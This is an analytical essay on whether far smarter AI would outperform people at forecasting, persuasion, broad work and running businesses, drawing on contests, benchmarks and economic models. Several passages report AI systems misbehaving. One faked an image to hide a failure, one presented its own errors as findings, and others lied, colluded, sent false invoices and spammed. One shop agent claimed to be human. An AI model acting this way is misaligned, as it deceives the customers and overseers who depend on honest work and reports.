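Because λ is a property of the system, a better mind can improve a forecast only by starting with a smaller error or using a more accurate model. Barak and Edelman therefore expect extra ability to help most with medium-range forecasts. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip both "clocklike" questions, which simple rules answer well, and "cloud-like" questions, which no one can answer well.

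The formula applies to the detailed state of a system, but many useful predictions are less detailed. For example, we can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next July. It is also unclear what λ would be for a firm or an election, so the weather example shows only what kind of limit might exist, not how close people are to it.

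### Contests between people and machines

Forecasting contests directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction. The forecasting website Metaculus has compared AI bots with ten professional forecasters since 2024. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 round, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. It then combined the professionals into one team, and the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer into another. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

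Metaculus compares the teams by the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question,

bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

The scores below come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column converts each score into a probability.

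| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, if the professionals gave it 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer gap is far too small to show that either team was better. If they were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the best individual forecasters were still human.

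The bots did better still in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026). No AI had won before. Luck plays a large part in a single season, and rankings in such contests can mislead. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd in the spring Cup both against 1,130 people and against only the 54 people who answered most of the questions.

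A third comparison uses superforecasters, Tetlock's name for people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on its test. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for differences between the questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to comparing the latest AI systems with such old human forecasts. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. Good Judgment adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the Metaculus professionals are not its superforecasters, and that no leading AI company has accepted its invitation to a direct contest.

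Half the ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where prices reflect how likely traders think an event is. The superforecasters and many of the AI systems could see those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether their forecasts improved on the prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than if they had copied the price, and none did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters and an AI system made by the company Cassi came closest to beating the price.

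On a scale where answering 50% to every question scores 50, the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. They were this close partly because both started from the same good estimate.

### What a tie can mean

People and machines may now be equal because both have reached the limit of what anyone can predict. Or machines may be passing people on the way to much better forecasts, as they did in chess. The bots' gain of almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 fits the second explanation, but it also fits a rapid rise towards a limit they had not yet reached. Their further gain of one point by summer is too small to show which explanation is right.

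If people and machines made very different mistakes, averaging their forecasts would beat both teams, which would prove that neither was at the limit. The spread of the spring results implies that the teams' scores on a question typically differed by about 18 points, as when one gives 60% to what happens and the other gives 50%. Averaging forecasts that close gains less than half a point. We would expect such a small gain if both teams were near the same limit, but also if they read the same news and missed the same things.

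Other evidence suggests that people can still improve. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. This kind of error can be reduced, because anyone who notices a systematic bias can correct for it.

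Trading profits would also be evidence that forecasts can be improved. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a start-up founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If that was skill, the market's prices were far from the limit of accuracy. But people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about them, so a few such stories are weak evidence.

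Daniel Reeves argues against extrapolating the bots' progress in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. A 2010 study he co-wrote found that prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models for American football games, and 6% less for film earnings. Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict by keeping teams evenly matched. On Metaculus's questions, the professionals' Brier scores are 0.13 better than the score from forecasting 50% for everything, about three times the improvement in the football study. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that machines will far surpass the best people.

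Alexander also estimates how high a forecaster could score. On the scale he uses, answering 50% to every question scores −20, an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters score 35, the best human team scores 40–50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. He tries three assumptions about how far machines could surpass the best people.

| The remaining gain is as large as | Highest possible score | Probability the AI gives, on average, to an event that will happen when the market says 50% |
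|---|---|---|
| The gain from simple statistics to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| The best human team's lead over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Computers' lead over the best people in chess | 85 | 62% |

These are rough guesses, as Alexander says, and each takes the size of its gain from somewhere else. To match the original comparison, a machine would have to be as far above the best team as that team is above someone who answers 50% to everything. That would require a score between 100 and 120, but a score of 100 already means being certain of everything that happens, and a higher one is impossible. Even on the most generous of the three assumptions, a machine couldn't gain such a lead on this scale, though it might still make far more money than its rivals.

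All of this concerns questions about what will happen, but managers more often need to know what will happen if they act, such as whether sales will fall if they raise prices. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute is now testing forecasts of cause and effect with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. They could also replay the same position many times to learn the true probability of each outcome and so measure irreducible error directly, which nobody can do for an election.

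### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction is harder to test, because it covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. They note that many experiments don't measure this. In one evaluation of language models, some tests measured only whether people believed a claim, and others measured whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Researchers also can't ethically talk participants into doing themselves serious harm.

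Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 participants debate online against either another person or OpenAI's model GPT-4. When GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* treats this kind of result as a sign that the prediction is already failing. But the human debaters had no special training, and changing one's mind in a debate has no real consequences.

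*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could steer quiz takers towards right or wrong answers. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers went along with Claude about 68% of the time and with the human persuaders about 60%. They earned money for correct answers, so those whom Claude misled acted against their own interests. However, they did so because they believed something false, and it is easier to mislead people than to get them to do something they know will hurt them.

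The machine's lead seems smaller over experts. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts on polarized U.S. political issues*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested messages on 4,955 people. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as those of human persuasion experts, and did better on some issues.

If persuasion is already near its limit, larger models should be only slightly more persuasive than smaller ones, and early results fit that. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 24 models in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) and found that the largest were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), they studied conversations between 19 models and almost 77,000 people in Britain.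 For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, models moved opinions by about 1.6 more points on a 100-point scale. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would add about five points.

Increasing a model's size alone did little, but training it specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%, so the models had not reached the limit. Much of the gain came from presenting more factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The models tested are much weaker than those of late 2026, and the experiments mostly measured opinions after one short conversation, so they don't show how a machine would compare with the best human negotiator over several months.

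Barak and Edelman doubt that extra intelligence helps much with persuasion, because even a clever adult struggles to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. One of their readers answered that people are much better at this than another dog would be, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. Similarly, a manager who can't argue a lender into extending a loan may find terms that leave the lender better off. That takes some skill at persuasion, but mainly a good understanding of what the lender needs.

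### Strategy without distant prediction

A planner can often rely less on prediction by checking the situation regularly and adjusting. Suppose again that errors double every two days. The error in a single forecast will grow about 1,000-fold after 20 days, but a manager who measures the situation again every two days never works with an error more than twice the original. Similarly, a shop that checks its stock every evening doesn't need to know next month's demand exactly. Chaos limits how far ahead a machine can predict, but detecting problems sooner and reacting faster reduces how far ahead it needs to predict.

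Chess engines have a large advantage over the best human players, even though they rarely calculate to the end of the game from its early positions. They win by choosing slightly better positions, move after move, and by revising their plans when the opponent replies. This weakens the argument that a superior strategist would need plans too elaborate to work in the real world. The example of chess doesn't show that a machine could do the same in business, because chess has fixed rules and no hidden information.

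Fresher information can also extend the horizon faster than the formula suggests. If a manager's reports arrive 30 days late, receiving them at once lets the manager forecast 30 days further ahead. Dominus's figures show a small version of this effect. On 3,175 ForecastBench questions, market prices had a Brier score of 0.0843 on the day the forecasters saw them and 0.0767 ten days later, so newer prices alone improved the score by 9%. A machine that read every message in a firm as it arrived would gain in this way until it had all the information that the firm's staff and sensors could provide.

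The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy makes a more basic objection to the comparison with weather. Weather stays within a fixed range, so the effect of any small push eventually can't be told apart from random variation. Wealth and technology have no such range, and a firm that gets ahead can use its gains to extend its lead.

Suppose that better decisions add three percentage points a year to a firm's growth compared with a rival's, while luck typically moves the gap by 20 points a year in either direction. After one year, the better-run firm is ahead only 56% of the time. Although no one could predict either firm's sales in a given year, the advantage from better decisions grows in proportion to time, while good and bad luck partly cancel. The better-run firm is therefore ahead 77% of the time after 25 years and 93% after a century.

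Barak replies that a system's future is partly predictable and partly chaotic, and that a fairly simple rule captures most of the predictable part. In the example, that rule might be to keep investing in better machinery. Anyone who knows the rule can follow it, including a human manager with an AI adviser. The machine would then keep its three-point advantage only while it kept finding improvements its rivals had not yet copied.

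## Can one AI system lead in every domain, including running a business?

Finding improvements that rivals haven't copied takes knowledge of many fields. A failing firm may need a cheaper lease, a better stock system and an answer to a lawsuit in the same month. Machines are most clearly ahead in chess and mathematics, while the single system imagined in the original argument would also be far ahead in chemistry, law and business.

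### Breadth and depth

Nobody masters more than a few fields. If each takes ten years to learn, someone with a 40-year career can master four. An AI that performed 90% as well as an expert in each of 100 fields would beat that person in most of the other 96. It would be skilled in more fields than any human, though specialists would still outperform it in their own.

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that AI could already have passed people in this sense. One person can learn only a small share of all fields and can't transfer a skill directly to someone else, but developers can combine programs. Yampolskiy thought that an agent with all the abilities AI had in 2020, such as translating between hundreds of languages and winning most games, would outperform any person on average across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. That average depends on how we count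 problems. Translation among 100 languages could count as one field or as 4,950 language pairs, and the second count makes a translation program look much broader.

Single models now have much of this breadth without anyone combining programs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes giving very different jobs to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. It turned a small keyboard into a games console at the first attempt, although there were apparently no public instructions for doing so. It also rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. Few people could do both jobs. But the first version of the course was accurate but joyless, and the model explained the rhythm of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. An Auden scholar would probably have done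 that part better.

An AI system that only matched a firm's lawyer, accountant and engineer would mainly save the firm money and the time those people spend explaining things to each other. To give the firm better advice than it gets now, the system would have to be better than each of them at their own job.

### Do an AI's abilities rise together?

If AI abilities are linked the way human abilities are, a machine with a large lead in mathematics should also do well in law and management. AI models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, as people do. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor.

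The research group Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models that took different tests on one scale. In simplified form,

expected score on a test = 1/(1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The formula is much like Elo's, with a test in place of the opponent. It works well only if one number per model predicts scores on many different tests.

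Epoch AI also calculates the index for separate subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best overall score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering.

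However, a strong correlation between skills across models doesn't show how the models compare with people. Suppose three generations of a model score 40, 70 and 95 in mathematics and 5, 10 and 14 in shopkeeping, and the best person scores 80 in both. The correlation between the two skills is almost perfect, yet the third generation has overtaken the best person in mathematics and is far behind in shopkeeping. The correlation may also come largely from computing power and data, because models with more of both improve at most of what developers train them to do. In that case, a skill that is hard to train would lag behind.

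### The case against a single scale

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that any overall score is arbitrary, because nobody can list all possible tasks and say how much each should count. Suppose a machine scores 100 in mathematics and 20 in sales, while a person scores 60 in both. With equal weights, they tie at 60. The machine leads by 80 to 60 if mathematics counts three times as much as sales, but trails by 40 to 60 if the weights are reversed.

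The paper also warns against judging a machine by its oddest mistakes. An image program may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, but people fall for optical illusions that might seem just as silly to another kind of mind.

If a general factor drives AI progress, improvement in mathematics should come with improvement in other fields, and machines may pass the best people in one field after another until they lead in all of them. If AI is a strange intelligence, people will probably stay ahead in some fields for as long as machines work differently from brains.

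If a machine is ahead in some fields and behind in others, its overall rank depends on how the fields are weighted, which is a good reason not to rank it. A machine that is ahead in every field comes first under any weights. Whether one system could get that far depends partly on whether AI is catching up in the fields where it is weakest.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains the method. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and has up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. Human judges then compare its work with a paid professional's.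 The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

The best score was 2.5% in October 2025 and 15.8% in mid-2026, when the Center tested Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, which is strong evidence that AI is catching up in work well outside mathematics.

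A score of 41.3% is also closer to the professionals' level than it sounds, because an AI exactly as good as the professionals would win only about 50% of the projects if there were no ties. But even a perfect score would show only that the AI never did worse than the freelancer who happened to do each project, so the index can't reveal a lead as large as the best freelancer's over the worst.

The Center found that models' success rates did not fall as projects took people longer. The models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some artwork and code in minutes that would take a person hours. They also disguised some failures. On one project, GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model of a bathroom, then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it.

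Each project in the index comes with clear instructions, unlike much of a manager's work. Brand and Burnham (2026) make this point about the index and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect AI systems that score higher to be more useful, but don't expect a higher score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures how long a task a model can handle. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If that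 continued,

horizon after t months = 27 hours × 2^(t/3.6)

and models would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months.

The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

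Everyday work may be a harder test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's doubling rate, a 33-fold gap would put everyday work about 18 months behind the tests, but Naam finds that the internal horizons are growing more slowly, so the delay would be longer.

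Models also fell short on METR's tests of judgement. When asked to design new evaluations of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which works well when a computer can check the answer. It works less well for choosing a research direction or a firm's strategy, where results may take years to appear.

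### Tasks from a real workplace

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Its graders listed what they would expect from an employee and counted how many of those requirements each model met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of them in October. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

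*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results for six models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although their scores on the ECI are about equal. None of the six reached Epoch's standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

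Failing every task is less serious than it sounds, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do. Epoch removes tasks once AI masters them, so the remaining tasks are the ones that are still hard for AI.

A model can also meet most of a job's requirements but rarely complete the whole job. Suppose a job has ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time. It will meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it will meet all ten 60% of the time, so a modest gain in reliability could suddenly make a model useful for whole jobs.

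Tests of office work show the same gap between doing parts of a job and doing the whole job. AA-Briefcase gives models projects that would last several weeks, with thousands of emails, transcripts and data files to search. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the top model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the same model also had the best score, 51%, on a test of routine operations in eight business areas, including personnel and customer service. Both results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and probably understate what AI could do by December.

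### Running a simulated business

Running a business combines many of these tasks, and profit is a clear measure of success. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by putting it in charge of businesses, started with a simulated vending machine. The AI had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that the best models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes failed badly. Some misread delivery dates or forgot orders, and some fell into long "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. The failures didn't coincide with a model's working memory filling up, so lack of memory was probably not the cause.

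The second version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. The AI starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may quote absurd prices, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end, averaged over five runs. GPT-6 Astra led with about $15,500, and Claude Opus 5 came second with about $11,200. The best models kept working steadily all year and found cheap suppliers or bargained hard.

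Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, four times Astra's result. The best models' results have risen by about $822 a month, and at that rate they would take almost five more years to reach $63,000. The $63,000 is uncertain because it is an estimate of a good strategy's earnings rather than the average of people who played. The five-year projection is also uncertain because AI progress may not continue at the same rate.

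Some of the simulated profit came from methods a real firm couldn't safely use. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Claude Opus 5 lied and colluded with competitors while achieving a record result. A human manager who did the same could face lawsuits and lose the firm's customers, and a bank balance after one simulated year would not fully reflect either.

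In *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), Hamza Mudassir and colleagues had people and OpenAI's GPT-4o act as chief executives in a game based on the car industry. GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, but the game's board dismissed it sooner because it coped badly with sudden shocks such as a pandemic. This is some evidence that even an old model could make good routine decisions about products and prices. However, a game gives the manager a list of decisions, and much of a real chief executive's work is finding out what needs to be decided.

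### Real shops

In 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. It lost money, and staff talked it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, well below cost. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic and Andon Labs then gave it a newer model and made other changes for a second phase. Elsewhere, a vending machine that Andon Labs helped set up went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the AI running it to give away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

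In 2026, Andon Labs leased larger premises, a café in Stockholm, and gave an AI agent called Mona a budget and full authority to run it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described a promising start after two weeks. But ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before one of OpenAI's models replaced it. In September, a visitor to Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco found no customers and little worth buying, according to Slashdot's headline. The shop was losing money fast.

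Not all of these losses count against the AI, because new cafés and shops often lose money under human managers too, and neither the café nor the San Francisco shop was compared with a matched human-run business. The tungsten cubes and the free stock are stronger evidence against it, because an ordinary shopkeeper would have refused both.

### Starting a business

Other trials left the choice of business to the AI. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven models $300 and a computer each and telling them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Most of the agents chose to stay idle most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row. Running the models cost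 around $2,800, compared with the $360 they spent on their businesses.

Andon Labs tried again with stronger models and stricter rules. From 30 November 2026, three models each ran five businesses they had invented for 77 hours, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. Under the rules listed in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the models could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours and give easy refunds, and had to offer something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. Their ideas included same-day printed funeral programmes and overnight translation. The table uses the results for each business from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

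| Model | Sales, all five businesses | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money. Astra came first because it did the least, spending only $65 per business on advertising, but it would have done better to leave the $1,000 in the bank. Ranking businesses by profit after three days rewards caution, so Claude's 11 sales may be a better sign of ability. Few people could invent a business, find customers and make a profit in 77 hours either. The trial shows that the models weren't far enough above people to succeed under conditions in which most people would fail.

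The models seem better at planning a business than at operating one. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes a month of his time. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before cities invited bids. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of business students had produced the plan in a semester. The model estimated its chance of success at 20–40%. Mollick stopped the experiment before the business could take customers' money, partly because services the model had assumed would be easy to set up didn't exist yet. He thinks he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week.

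### The distance from a large organisation

These businesses are tiny compared with the firms in studies of human managers. A company with $1 billion in annual revenue takes in about 64,000 times the best model's final balance in the vending simulation. Size alone might not matter much to an AI that can copy itself, but large organisations also have problems that a vending machine doesn't. Departments compete for money, staff hide bad news, and it may take five years to learn whether a new factory was a good idea. An AI that strangers can talk into giving away its stock would do badly against a skilled negotiator.

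A manager also has to learn from experience, since no two firms are alike. Epoch AI tested this kind of learning by letting models attempt a complex board game repeatedly, and the results suggest that AI struggles to improve this way (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A new human manager usually knows far more about the firm's customers and staff after six months than on the first day. An AI that learned less in that time might start ahead of the human and then fall behind.

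In December 2026, the best AI systems could help solve mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for a century, but they could not reliably run a shop at a profit. This contrast fits the idea of strange intelligence. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance work fits the idea that abilities improve together, and it makes the present failures in business a poor guide to what machines will do in a few years.

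A better test would copy the experiments on human managers. Researchers could randomly assign a few dozen similar shops to people and AI systems, then swap the managers every six months so that good locations and lucky seasons would average out. They could include weak, average and excellent human managers to show how much people differ on the same task. If the best people earned $50,000 a year more than the worst, an AI would have to earn $50,000 a year more than the best people to surpass them by the same amount.

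## Would far greater intelligence bring proportionately greater results?

If an AI reasoned far better than the best manager, how much more it achieved would depend on what else the work needs. A brilliant manager with one delivery van can plan perfect routes, but the van still carries one load at a time. Planning and transport are complements, so each needs the other, and improving only one brings smaller and smaller gains. If the firm can sell a download instead of a parcel, clever work replaces the van, and the two are substitutes.

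### The saturation model

Kording and Marinescu build this distinction into their model of the economy. They divide work into a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as building, and an intelligence sector, which covers everything people could do remotely. If P is the output of the physical sector and I is the output of the intelligence sector, total output is

Y = (τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

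The weight τ, between 0 and 1, sets how much physical output matters. The exponent ρ, always below 1, sets how easily one kind of output can replace the other. The two are complements when ρ is negative and substitutes when it is positive. Since the variable I includes all intelligence work, a thousand copies of an ordinary manager would raise it, as one brilliant mind might.

The table uses τ = 0.5 and holds P at 1, so output is 1 when I is 1.

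| ρ | Output when I = 10 | Output when I = 100 | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.67 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| −0.1 | 2.96 | 7.69 | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 4.33 | 30.25 | No limit |

When ρ is −1, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(0.5/P + 0.5/I). If P stays at 1, raising I from 1 to 10 shrinks the second term in the denominator from 0.5 to 0.05, which raises output from 1 to 1.82. The first term stays at 0.5 however large I becomes, so output never reaches 2. When ρ is 0.5 and I is 100, output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

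A hundredfold increase in intelligence work brings less than a hundredfold result in every row. Output in this model is a kind of average of P and I, so it stays below I as long as P is lower. But a gain that is far less than proportionate can still be enormous. When ρ is −0.1, the two sectors are complements and output has a ceiling, but the ceiling is about a thousand times the starting output.

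Kording and Marinescu use −0.67 as their main value for ρ and also try values from −1 to −0.1. They set τ at 0.2, which puts the ceiling at 11 times the starting output instead of 2.8 times. They acknowledge that τ doesn't correspond directly to anything in the data, so their model explains why gains might level off but can't be used to predict at what level.

### Are intelligence and physical work complements?

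Nobody has measured ρ directly. Kording and Marinescu took their value from research on how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines, reasoning that machines resemble the physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The comparison is loose, because much factory labour is physical. Manufacturers' past choices are also weak evidence of what would happen if intelligence became a hundred times as plentiful.

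Computers are a closer parallel. Charles Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. According to Kording and Marinescu, information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. They also cite a Danish study in which workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3% of their time, although trials on particular tasks found gains of 15–56%.

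Those chatbots were much weaker than the AI of late 2026, but the economy still hasn't changed dramatically. The economics writer Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion (2026), observes that AI can now disprove famous conjectures while productivity growth is decent rather than amazing. We would expect this if intelligence and physical work are complements, but also if firms need years to reorganise around a new technology. The evidence is therefore more useful for explaining the slow start than for predicting the eventual limit on AI's economic effects.

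That ceiling moves as machines take over more kinds of work. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy of many complementary tasks, which they call weak links. They estimate that, within a given task, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Most of the benefit of automation therefore comes from shifting more tasks to machines.

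The last few tasks to be automated matter most. Suppose that output depends on ten equally important tasks, with ρ at −1. If machines make five of them instant and free, output only doubles, because the other five still take as long as before. With nine tasks instant and free, output rises tenfold, and with all ten it has no limit. An AI far better than people at nine parts of a manager's job could therefore achieve much less than one moderately good at all ten.

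People who accept that weak links limit growth disagree about how much. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Charles Jones's fastest scenario. The post predicts at least 30%, arguing that automation will happen sooner than Jones assumes. An economy doubles in less than six years at 13% growth and in less than three at 30%. The United States has averaged about 2% for 150 years.

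### Finding ways around the limits

Kording and Marinescu hold physical inputs (P) fixed when they show that output levels off as intelligence (I) rises, but a mind that could invent better tools would change P too. With ρ at −1 and I at 100, doubling P raises output from 1.98 to 3.92, and no increase in I alone could raise it that far. If P and I both rose a hundredfold, so would output. Physical inputs have grown slowly so far. Capital in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, and at that rate it doubles in about 21 years.

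Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discusses in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) what could hold back an AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He imagines millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and lists five limits on what they could achieve:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
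- **Lack of data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** No mind could predict a chaotic system much further ahead than people can.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and governments slow down even inventions that work.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

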